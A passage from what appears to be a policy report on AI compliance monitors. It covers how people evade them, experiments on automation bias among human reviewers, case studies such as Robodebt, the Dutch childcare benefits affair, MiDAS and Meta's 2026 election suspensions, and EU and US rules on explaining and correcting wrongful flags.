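Later payments fall only slightly after early mail audits. About half of all mail audits start early, and at that ratio the average mail audit would still raise later payments by about $550. The concern is therefore more that the IRS may be sending many mail audits at the wrong time than that they do harm overall.

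Nobody knows why the timing matters. Taxpayers might learn how little the IRS examines from a letter about one narrow issue, much as the fish vendors learned from inspections, but that would not explain why late letters don't have the same effect. The decline came mainly from people who had reported either no taxable income or more than about $70,000. Differences in the letters' subjects do not explain it.

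Many people do not seem to take audit letters seriously. In a survey that Beer and colleagues cite, most people the IRS had audited by mail said they had not been audited, and about 40% never respond to the letters. The IRS did over 80% of its audits in person in the 1990s, but by 2023 it did about 85% by mail. Beer and colleagues attribute the change partly to tighter budgets and partly to digitalization and AI, which make it easier to find discrepancies without a visit. An agency that automates its choice of cases also tends to automate what happens next, and a letter affects later returns less dependably than a visit does.

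Beer and colleagues measured the total tax people reported, so an offset like the one in Ecuador would have shown up as a small effect. The large increases after in-person audits are therefore good evidence of more honest reporting. These taxpayers may still have left some income undeclared, because income that nobody reports is missing from the data both before and after the audit, and only a later random audit of the same people could reveal it.

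### Companies that write for software

The closest evidence on text-reading software comes from the stock market. US companies file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and many investors use programs to read them. These programs don't monitor compliance, since no rule forbids negative language, but companies have a similar reason to care how the programs score their reports.

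Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* that companies with more machine readers make their filings easier for software to process and avoid language that algorithms rate as negative. In an earlier draft, they measured these effects in about 325,000 filings from 2004 to 2016. They counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in one day. By that definition, machines made 39% of downloads in 2003 and 78% in 2016.

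In 2011 two finance researchers, Loughran and McDonald, published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and it became a standard tool for programs that score filings. Almost three-quarters of the negative words on an earlier, general list from Harvard, such as "liability", are usually neutral in finance. If companies adapt to machines, those with many machine readers should have started avoiding the words on the new list after 2011.

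A 10,000-word filing contains an average of about 163 words from the new list of negative words. After 2011, a company with many more machine downloads than usual (one standard deviation) used about ten fewer of them, compared with its earlier pattern. Its use of words on the Harvard list did not fall and may have risen slightly, which suggests that companies replaced some words with synonyms. A company that had better news would probably have used fewer words from both lists.

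The companies with the most machine readers and those with the fewest had followed similar trends until 2011, which strengthens the case that the new list caused the change. But machine readers are more common among large and heavily traded companies, which may have changed their writing for other reasons, such as better legal advice. The published paper adds a second test based on BERT, a language model that became available in 2018 and processes whole sentences instead of counting words.

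Synonyms should be less effective against today's LLMs. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) points out that an LLM can take in an entire annual report and find a particular footnote within seconds. But a company can still leave information out if no rule requires it. Bertomeu's model in *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* predicts that companies will do this more as investors rely more on AI. When a company says nothing about a problem, an AI system may invent an answer that conceals the omission. Investors who know that AI invents things will also trust the company's actual disclosures less, so the company gains less from being open. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, companies whose information was processed more by AI did cut back on voluntary disclosure.

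Silence breaks no rule in this case, but it would matter to a bank that used an LLM to check its traders' messages for signs of insider dealing. If the traders discussed it in person instead, the LLM would flag fewer messages, and the bank would have no messages showing that anything was wrong.

### How to tell evasion from compliance

A drop in flags can mean that violators have complied, moved elsewhere (displacement) or changed only what the monitor measures (gaming). An operator can tell these apart with two further kinds of data, an independent check on the conduct it monitors and a measure of violations elsewhere:

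| Violators' response | Flags | Violations where the monitor looks | Violations elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Fall | Fall | Unchanged |
| Displacement | Fall | Fall | Rise |
| Gaming | Fall | Unchanged | Unchanged |

In Chile, the mystery shoppers supplied both kinds of data by visiting inspected and uninspected markets and asking for fish that was not on display. They found all three responses at once. Satellite data did the same for air pollution and suggested brief compliance without displacement. In Ecuador, researchers could see that companies had reported higher costs, but nobody had an independent record of all their actual costs, so it is unclear how much of the increase was gaming.

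Suppose a bank tightens its filter for cash deposits just under $10,000 and alerts fall by half. Some customers may have split the same money into smaller deposits (gaming), others may have switched to cryptocurrency (displacement), and the rest may have given up. The bank could detect splitting from each customer's total deposits over several months, and some of the displacement from transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. But if a customer took cash to another bank, only an authority with data from both banks could detect the move.

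Coded language creates the same difficulty on platforms. If a platform bans a slur and users replace it with a harmless-looking word, removals will fall, and measured prevalence may fall too. If people who know the slang relabel samples from before and after the ban and find as much abuse in both, the ban has changed only the vocabulary. Neither sample would include what users posted after leaving for another platform.

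Operators of AI monitors could also copy the Chilean design. A platform could apply a stricter filter to a random half of its accounts for a month, then have people label a sample of posts from both halves, whether or not the filter flagged them. A bank could do the same with a new alert rule, although it would still have to apply the legally required checks to everyone. The comparison would show whether violations had fallen or had become harder to recognize.

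## Experiments with human reviewers who are advised by AI

A monitor can flag somebody who broke no rule, and the usual safeguard is a person who checks the flag before anyone acts on it. How well this works depends mostly on how many wrong flags the reviewer accepts. The monitor in the earlier bank example produced 9,000 correct flags and 99,900 wrong ones. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags. If they also confirm 1% of the wrong ones, 89% of the confirmed flags are right. That share falls to 45% if they confirm 10% of the wrong ones, and to 14% if they confirm half.

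Experiments can measure how often reviewers make this mistake, because the researchers decide in advance which advice is wrong.

### How people misuse advice

A reviewer can accept wrong advice (automation bias), reject right advice (algorithm aversion) or follow advice only when it fits a stereotype (selective adherence). With a compliance monitor, automation bias harms innocent people, algorithm aversion lets violators go, and selective adherence concentrates the mistakes on one group. Automation bias also includes failing to act because the software raised no alarm, and a reviewer who sees only flagged cases cannot correct that mistake.

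*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the general public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets were more careful about wrong advice but not similarly more willing to accept right advice, so training reviewers to doubt a monitor may help keep them from following its wrong advice but not from rejecting its right advice.

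Selective adherence is harder to detect because the reviewer neither trusts nor distrusts the software in general. In an experiment with forecasts of teachers' performance, participants were more likely to accept a forecast of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the forecast came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

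In other settings, too, people tend to follow advice that matches their own opinion. *'Just like I thought'* tested Dutch police officers with a mock system that recommended where to patrol or whom to watch for crime. The officers followed recommendations that agreed with their intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. This tendency would lead officers with good judgment to resist a faulty recommendation, but it would also limit how much a fair system could correct an officer's prejudice.

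Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI designed to be fair or one that discriminated. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, regardless of which AI gave it. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) had earlier reported that they "largely ignored AI advice". The two findings are compatible if each decision was a choice between two people, because someone who ignored the advice would still agree with it about half the time. The advice did have some influence, since the fair AI reduced gender bias, though not nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

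### An experiment on reporting illegal posts

Under the DSA, anyone can notify a platform of illegal content, but the notice has to explain why the content is illegal. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested whether an LLM could help people write these notices. Like reviewers who check a monitor's flags, the participants had to judge a post against a written rule with advice that might be wrong, although their task was to report posts.

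The researchers recruited people in Germany through an online panel and analyzed results from 450 of them, 150 in each of three groups. Everyone saw twelve invented posts, ten of which were harmless and two of which broke German law, for example by inciting hatred or offering drugs for sale. Participants had to pick the legal provision that a post violated, explain their choice and recommend an action.

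One group had no AI. In another, the AI highlighted a single provision and gave a short reason. In the last group, it highlighted nothing and gave arguments for and against several provisions. For each participant with AI, the advice was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. If the post incited hatred against foreigners, the wrong advice might favor a closely related provision (public incitement to crime), one that was too broad (insult) or an irrelevant one (forging data). The table gives the share of participants who still picked the correct provision:

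| AI's advice | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 87% | 82% |
| Wrong but closely related | about 23% | about 76% |
| Wrong and too broad | about 44% | about 78% |
| Wrong and irrelevant | about 75% | about 70% |
| All wrong advice | 46% | 74% |

Rates marked "about" are estimates based on the odds ratios that Sekwenz and colleagues report. Plausible mistakes did the most damage. When reviewers saw a single suggestion, wrong but closely related advice cut accuracy by more than 60 percentage points, while irrelevant advice cut it by about 12. Showing reviewers arguments on both sides removed most of the harm from plausible mistakes but did not help with irrelevant ones, which most people noticed anyway.

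AI compliance monitors tend to flag innocent cases that look like violations. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the 0.5% of tweets that an AI model rated most hateful. On average, 38% of them were merely offensive, with profane or aggressive language that did not target a protected group.

Reviewers took longer to decide when they saw arguments on both sides. When the AI was right, their median decision time was 236 seconds, compared with 204 for a single suggestion, and their accuracy was about five points lower, although that difference could be due to chance. If these figures are accurate, showing both sides produces more correct answers than a single suggestion when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. In the experiment, it was wrong half the time.

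Picking the right provision more often did not lead people to recommend milder action. When the advice was too broad, 81.5% of participants with a single suggestion recommended a severe measure, such as removing the post or suspending the account, compared with 91.7% of those who saw arguments on both sides. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.149). Sekwenz and colleagues call these severe recommendations over-removal, but all of the posts were illegal, so removing them may well have been right. They also did not compare these rates with the rates under correct advice, so it is unclear whether overbroad advice made anyone harsher.

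Neither kind of AI help improved people's written explanations for their reports. The experiment provides little evidence about mistaken reports of harmless posts, because the researchers excluded people who made such reports from at least part of the analysis.

### Can required review make things worse?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human review can do harm. His argument runs roughly as follows:

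1. Policies allow agencies to use risky algorithms as long as a person oversees the decisions.
2. People cannot reliably catch the algorithms' mistakes.
3. The requirement therefore makes flawed algorithms look safe without making them safe.
4. It also shifts the blame for mistakes from the leaders and vendors responsible for the algorithm to the staff who use it.

Green bases the first claim on 41 policy documents, mostly laws and bills. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, fourteen emphasize that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody approve every result without really looking at it.

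Green's most important claim is that people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green cites research in which London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. In some studies, explanations made people trust wrong advice more. Green also thinks the task is unreasonable, since agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to find its errors.

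This evidence is enough to reject the assumption that review works, but not to conclude that it never does. Green mentions an exception, described in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), in which child-welfare workers overrode many of the mistakes of a tool that scored reports of abuse and neglect. Reviewers of a compliance monitor also often have an advantage over judges, who can't look up whether a defendant will commit a crime next year. A tax examiner, for example, can ask for receipts, and with that new evidence doesn't need to be better than the monitor at interpreting the original data. Green's objection is much stronger when the reviewer sees only what the monitor saw, as often happens with posts.

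It is harder to test whether the requirement makes flawed tools look safe, because that depends on what agencies would do without it. Some might improve the algorithm or abandon it, as Green recommends. Others might use the algorithm without review, much as Meta is replacing human reviewers with LLMs.

As an example of shifting blame, Green cites the Austrian employment service, which praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision but called it merely a "second opinion" when people raised concerns. He relies on individual cases, so it is unclear how common this is. A law could also hold an agency's leaders responsible while still requiring review. But better reviewers would not stop leaders from shifting blame, because some mistakes would remain and leaders could still blame the reviewers for them.

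Green would keep human review, but before adopting a tool, agencies would have to publish evidence that the review works and obtain approval from the public or an elected body. Walter (2023) similarly recommends relying on human monitors only for tasks where they have been proven effective. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that US courts defer to agencies that have properly audited their AI tools. One such audit could cover thousands of decisions, whereas case-by-case review has to succeed each time.

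### Designing better review

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) is more hopeful. It describes what a reviewer needs, including access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions, and discusses factors in the software, the person and the workplace that help or hinder these conditions.

Besides presenting arguments on both sides, an interface can ask reviewers for their own judgment before it shows the AI's. Green cites studies in which this improved decisions. This is hard to do with a monitor, because reviewers know that the monitor has already flagged every case in their queue. An operator could mix in some unflagged cases, which would take reviewers' time but also uncover some violations the monitor missed.

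Reviewers also need enough time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research that complex tasks and time pressure may increase reliance on software, while having to answer to other people reduces automation bias. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* estimates that if AI ranked tweets and people reviewed the worst first, preventing most engagement with hateful tweets would take roughly 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic. Platforms report fewer moderators than this, although hiring enough would cost less than the maximum fines they face.

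Many organizations could easily track how often reviewers override the AI, and some European guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that review is a formality. But an override rate doesn't measure whether the overrides are right. Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 flags, of which 400 are correct, and each cancels 300. If the first reviewer cancels only wrong flags, the share of flags that are correct rises from 40% to 57%. If the second cancels 150 wrong flags and 150 correct ones, that share falls to 36%.

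To tell these reviewers apart, the operator can secretly add test cases with known answers to the queue. The share of wrong flags a reviewer accepts would measure automation bias, and the share of correct flags they reject would measure algorithm aversion. Pairs of cases that differ only in a name or nationality would reveal selective adherence. The operator needs a fair number of test cases, because a reviewer who accepts 20 of 100 wrong flags could have a true error rate from about 12% to 28%. The cases must also look real, or reviewers will take extra care with them, much as polluters cut emissions on days when samples are taken. Known answers are easier to get for a platform, which can ask experts to label old posts, than for a bank, which seldom learns whether a customer was laundering money.

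### From online volunteers to professionals with quotas

Sekwenz and colleagues randomly assigned people to the interfaces, so their finding that a single wrong suggestion misled more people is fairly reliable for the people and posts they tested. The error rates are unlikely to be the same for professional moderators. Participants received £1.60 plus a bonus of up to £2, and took three to four minutes over an illegal post when the AI was right. At that pace, a moderator would review about 120 to 140 posts in an eight-hour day. A moderator with a daily quota of 500 would have less than a minute per post.

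How often the advice is wrong also affects how reviewers use it. Reviewers whose software is almost always right may stop checking it, while bank investigators who dismiss nine alerts out of ten may stop taking alerts seriously. Experience could help, since someone who has seen thousands of cases knows which mistakes are common. An experiment with a single short session can't measure how these effects build up over months.

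None of these experiments involved fraud investigators or tax examiners. The closest were the banking professionals who made lending decisions in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues. Green suggests testing a tool on laypeople first, then on practitioners, and monitoring how staff use it after adoption. Secret test cases would suit that last stage because they measure the same mistakes as an experiment, but under real working conditions such as quotas and end-of-shift fatigue.

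## Case reports: wrongful flags and who answered for them

Secret test cases can measure how often reviewers accept a wrong flag, but not how the flag affects the person flagged. Court rulings, official inquiries, regulators' decisions and press reports describe the effects of wrong flags from monitors in the Netherlands, Australia and Michigan and on Meta's platforms.

These cases are a biased sample because inquiries and lawsuits usually follow failures. They therefore can't show how often monitors fail or whether monitoring does more good than harm. They are better evidence of how a wrong flag becomes a penalty, why the mistake persists and who bears the consequences.

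### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents can claim an allowance toward the cost of childcare. From 2013, the tax authority's benefits office used a model to choose which claims its staff should check by hand. *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021), the Dutch data regulator's decision to fine the finance minister, describes a self-learning algorithm that estimated the risk of an error from dozens of indicators, such as the number of children. From March 2016 to October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. A foreign nationality, combined with other indicators, made a manual check more likely.

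The algorithm counted applicants as non-Dutch only if they had no Dutch nationality at all, although summaries of the affair, such as the one by the law firm Clifford Chance (2022), often link it to people with dual nationality. The office unlawfully kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationality until June 2020, and it used nationality in its searches for organized fraud, but the regulator treated these as separate violations.

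The office had added the indicator because of what earlier checks had found, which is risky if staff checked some groups more often than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of claims contain an error whatever the applicant's nationality, and that staff check 5% of Dutch claims and 30% of non-Dutch ones. They will find errors in 0.5% of all Dutch claims and 3% of non-Dutch ones. A model that treats unchecked claims as correct would then rate non-Dutch applicants six times as risky as Dutch ones. The minister conceded that the indicator had no proper objective basis.

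The regulator ruled that the use of nationality was unnecessary and discriminatory. That finding does not depend on how often the model was right, which the ruling does not establish. A flag led only to a manual check. The worst harm came later, when officials demanded large repayments from parents who had made small mistakes or none.

In April 2017, the regulator received a tip about the use of nationality, but the indicator stayed in the model for another 18 months. The regulator reported its findings in July 2020 and imposed a €2.75 million fine in November 2021.

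By then the regulator was also investigating the tax office's blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The news agency AP (2022) reports that the list held 270,000 people and quotes the regulator's chairman as saying that the tax office had often wrongly labeled people as fraudsters for over six years. Staff consulted the list when assessing tax returns and benefit claims and when building risk models, so an unfounded suspicion could influence later flags. The regulator fined the tax office another €3.7 million in April 2022. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022), a summary by the EU's board of data regulators, lists inaccurate data and poor security among the violations.

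The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, although the prime minister, Mark Rutte, went on to lead the next government. The finance ministry paid both fines out of public funds. Compensation is a much larger expense. In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wronged, and at that rate the first fine would have compensated 91 of them.

### Robodebt in Australia

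Robodebt was the popular name for a program that tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits between July 2015 and November 2019. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the official inquiry's overview of how the program worked. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office knew only what employers had reported, often for a whole year. When the employer's figure conflicted with what the person had declared, the system asked them to explain the difference online. If they did not explain it satisfactorily, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period, recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and raised a debt.

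Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $150 in a fortnight. She earned nothing while she was on benefits, so she owes nothing. But averaged over the year, her income is $500 a fortnight, so the system calculates that she was overpaid $175 in each of the 13 fortnights and owes $2,275.

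The government later admitted that it had no legal basis for debts that relied solely on averaging. It had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

Some of the people whose debts were unlawful had still been overpaid. The settlement has a category for those whose debt, once staff recalculated it properly, was at least as large as the amount collected. So not every flag was factually wrong, but it is hard to say how many were, because the system raised debts without collecting the payslips needed to check them.

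The department had compared the same two sets of data for years without such trouble. Its staff used to pick about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contact the people concerned and, if necessary, ask their employers for details. Under Robodebt, the department sent 20,000 letters a *week* and left recipients to find the details, sometimes for jobs they had held five years earlier. Its website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The letters left out the compliance team's telephone number to make people respond online.

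Many people never responded to the letters. In 2015 trials, only about 40% made contact, and some letters went to old addresses. By late January 2017, the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

The government received several clear warnings:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | The proposal to cabinet did not mention averaging |
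| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press and a national welfare council described wrong debts | Ministers defended the program and attacked its critics |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible | The department never had the draft finalized |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped the practice in November |

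An administrative tribunal also canceled a number of the debts because averaging did not prove that the money was owed. The department corrected those cases and kept using the method on everyone else. It could do so quietly because the tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level.

The national ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017. After officials misled him, he concluded that the system's rules matched the law, and ministers cited this conclusion against their critics for years. The scheme ended only after two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019.

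Officials appeared much more to blame once more documents were available. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judge wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the program was unlawful. The Royal Commission then obtained over 958,000 documents. It found in 2023 that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the plan to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled by failing to make an obvious inquiry.

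The commission referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption agency. NACC (2026), the agency's announcement of its findings, reports that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One misled another department in 2015, and the other misled the ombudsman in 2017. The agency cleared the other four. It said it did not refer the two to prosecutors, because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

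The new documents also allowed victims to reopen their first settlement, which had paid $112 million on top of the refunds. In 2025 the government agreed to a second settlement worth up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation, and the court approved it in June 2026. Anyone who repaid all or part of a debt that was based wholly on averaging can take $1,750 without proving a loss or ask for an individual assessment, which may take until July 2028. People whose relatives died as a result of a debt can also claim if they became mentally ill themselves.

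About 125,000 people have registered for compensation, far fewer than the 433,000 who received an unlawful debt. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. In 2015 the government expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan made a similar mistake from October 2013 to August 2015, when a computer system called MiDAS decided many unemployment fraud cases without staff review. When a claim conflicted with an employer's records, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants who did not reply within ten days could be found guilty of fraud by default. The state then demanded the benefits back, along with a penalty of up to four times the amount.

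The state's unemployment agency later reviewed about 22,000 of these automated findings and decided that 93% did not involve fraud. That is a precision of 7%, close to the 8% of the hypothetical bank monitor with ten million payments. A bank's investigator would review such a flag before anyone acted on it, but MiDAS imposed penalties without that review.

Claimants sued in 2015. The agency stopped issuing fully automated findings that summer and refunded about $21 million. The claim for damages took much longer because the state argued it could not be sued for them. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages for a violation of their constitutional right to due process. The state settled for $20 million that October.

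### Meta in the 2026 elections

Meta's errors in the autumn of 2026 lasted hours or weeks instead of years, but they came just before elections. The evidence for them is also much thinner, consisting mostly of press reports and the company's own statements.

On October 17, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, during a day of events that encouraged early voting. In *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*, Legum (2026) reports that the account went offline at about 1:30 p.m. for roughly 90 minutes and that organizers could not post again until after 5 p.m. Meta called the suspension an error and said that accounts that post, share or comment very often can trigger its automated systems.

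The next day Meta gave a different explanation. Its engineers had found that a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, triggered the system by reading profiles, posts and hashtags, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026). Meta said that these rapid requests "resembled automated bot traffic", in a statement quoted in Torff's *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026).

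The second explanation may well be right, since engineers often need a day to trace a fault. But no outsider can check either explanation without Meta's records. Both also describe the usual weakness of anomaly detection, which is that it can flag a protest movement because its traffic is bound to be unusual on the day of its protest.

Ten days later, Instagram suspended a page that Angie Nixon, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida, used to reach Latino voters. She was holding a rally at the time, a week before the election. The notice cited Meta's rules on account integrity and gave her until April 25, 2027, to appeal (Carbonaro, 2026, *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally*). The page was back by the next morning, but an appeal with a six-month deadline would be little help to a candidate who lost an account in the last days of a campaign.

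The dispute in Brazil was more serious. *Meta restringe anúncios de Lula a 10 dias do 1º turno* (Luiz, 2026) reports that on September 24, ten days before the first round of the presidential election, President Lula's campaign was appealing to Meta to lift a restriction on the account it used for advertisements. The campaign later went to the electoral court. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) describes the campaign's evidence, which included limits on the sharing of some of Lula's posts and a translation error by Meta's software, which changed a comment calling his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, a "future prisoner" to "future president".

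On October 10 the court gave Meta 48 hours to explain itself. *TSE manda Meta esclarecer restrições a postagens da campanha de Lula* (Richter, 2026) quotes the judge's reason for the order, which was that the events had taken place in an environment only Meta controls. Five days later the court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. It found the company's first answer insufficient, and on October 19 gave Meta 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate.

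Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. But a Brazilian newspaper reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were more restricted than Bolsonaro's. Prosecutors at the electoral court argued that the errors differed between the candidates and that this undermined the technical explanation.

It does weaken the explanation, but errors can be one-sided without anyone intending it. If one campaign posts twice as often, or its opponents report it more, the same faulty filter will restrict it more. To tell bias from such a fault, the court would need a record of every restriction on both campaigns, and of how often each posted and was reported by users. Bolsonaro's campaign eventually joined the case and also complained of unfair treatment.

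Lula won on October 25. By early November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta, and federal prosecutors had filed a separate civil suit over blocked accounts. The threatened daily fine was roughly equal to 15 seconds of Meta's revenue in the previous year. The orders still led Meta to give the court a list of 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts.

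Ordinary users have no such guarantee. Constantin reported that when people wrongly lost private accounts in 2026, often only another AI system answered their appeals. A candidate can go to the press or an electoral court, but few people will sue over lost family photos. Ordinary users' cases are therefore much less likely to lead to a ruling or an inquiry, and are known mainly from complaints.

### How much of this was AI?

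The two cases with the most thoroughly documented errors did not involve a trained model:

| Case | What produced the flag | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | A trained model, alongside searches by staff | Staff checked the claim and decided |
| Robodebt | A fixed rule | The system raised a debt unless the person disproved it |
| MiDAS | Fixed rules | The system found fraud and imposed a penalty |
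| Meta, autumn 2026 | Automated systems of undisclosed design | The restriction took effect at once |

Robodebt and MiDAS are evidence of what happens when an agency treats a flag as proof, which it can do with any kind of monitor. They should not be cited as evidence that machine learning is inaccurate. Robodebt "was not technically an AI system", as a lawyer points out in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, and its central step was a division that anyone could do on paper.

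The No Kings case is also not good evidence about the LLMs that are replacing Meta's human reviewers. If Meta's account is accurate, a security system meant to detect bots suspended the page, and nobody had judged the content of any post. Such a system might use a trained model or just a limit on requests per minute.

The kind of technology affects how easily outsiders can find a mistake. Once people knew that Robodebt averaged income, a law professor could explain from the statute why that was wrong. A Dutch parent could not work out that nationality had raised a claim's score, and a regulator with access to the system had to establish that. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that a public body have the power to audit automated decisions. Publication might be enough for a fixed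 rule, but a trained model also needs the audit because its code does not show which groups it flags more often.

### What the cases have in common

In each case, the flagged person had to correct a mistake that the operator was better placed to check. People flagged by Robodebt had to find old payslips, although the department had the legal power to get the same information from employers. Michigan's claimants had ten days to answer a questionnaire. Meta suspended accounts before inviting appeals. Leaving corrections to the flagged person saves the operator work, but it also means that a failure to reply is treated as evidence of guilt, as in the IRS's audits by mail.

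The operators also had reasons to discount warnings. A complaint from someone accused of fraud looks self-interested and seems to concern a single case. Robodebt's savings target depended on the debts being real, so officials who accepted the criticism would have had to tell ministers that the money did not exist. In the Dutch case, the regulator's tip came 18 months before the indicator disappeared. Elections leave no time for such delays, which may be why the Brazilian court set its deadlines in hours.

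Robodebt then automated the error and applied it to hundreds of thousands of people. A caseworker who misunderstands the law might wrong a few hundred people in a career, and a colleague may well decide the next case correctly. Appeals could not keep up, since the tribunal canceled debts one at a time while the system sent thousands of new letters every week. The appeals would have done far more good if each successful one had obliged the department to check all its other cases for the same error.

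## Law and watchdog audits: who must explain and correct a flag

People flagged by Robodebt had to work out how the system had calculated their debts, and each successful appeal corrected only that person's case. An operator can owe four duties to a person it flags: to tell them, to give reasons, to have a human reconsider, and to repair the harm if the flag was wrong. There is an accountability gap when nobody is required or able to do these things.

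The table gives the general rules for posts that platforms remove, suspicious activity reports that banks file, and tax audits. It leaves out many exceptions.

| Flag | Tell the person | Give reasons | Let a human reconsider | Repair the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed post, EU | Required | Required | Required on complaint | Restore the post |
| Removed post, US | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty | Platform largely protected from lawsuits |
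| Bank report, EU | Forbidden | Forbidden | No appeal against the report | Hard to claim for a secret report |
| Bank report, US | Forbidden | Forbidden | No appeal against the report | Bank protected from lawsuits over the report |
| Tax audit, EU | Usually required | For the tax bill, seldom for the selection | Appeal against the tax bill | Refund |
| Tax audit, US | Required | For the tax bill, not for the selection | Appeal against the tax bill | Refund with interest |

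The EU and the United States differ greatly on posts but hardly at all on bank reports.

### Removed posts

The final text of the DSA (Council of the European Union, 2022) covers removed posts, demoted posts and suspended accounts. Under Article 17, by the time a restriction takes effect, platforms must give the user the statement of reasons that they also file in the public database. The statement must include the facts behind the decision.

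Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, which cannot be left to software alone. Under Article 21, the user can also turn to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which normally has 90 days to decide. The user pays a nominal fee at most, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The body's decision is not binding, so the user may still need to go to court.

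Article 17 does not apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content", or roughly spam. This exception could be large, since spam made up 46% of the ordinary items that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025. The exception does not cover innocent posts mistaken for spam, but the platform decides which posts are spam when it would have to give reasons. Facebook restored about 105,000 items in those six months after users complained about spam removals.

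The rule on complaints is also vague, since "supervision" could mean that a person reads each complaint or that a person oversees the software that answers them. Reading every complaint would be feasible. Facebook users in the EU filed about 6 million complaints about removals and closed accounts in that half-year, which about 450 full-time reviewers could handle at four minutes each.

US federal law gives ordinary users no comparable rights. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over what they remove, so an American whose post is removed depends on whatever appeal the platform chooses to offer.

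### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to many kinds of monitors. Article 22 restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows such decisions only with the person's explicit consent, where a contract requires them, or where a law authorizes them. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

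An operator might try to escape these limits by having an employee sign off on every score. The EU's highest court made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use to decide on loans. SCHUFA argued that only the banks made decisions. According to *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023), a press release on the ruling, the score itself is an automated decision if banks give it "a determining role". The National Law Review quotes the test as whether the user of the score "draws strongly" on it.

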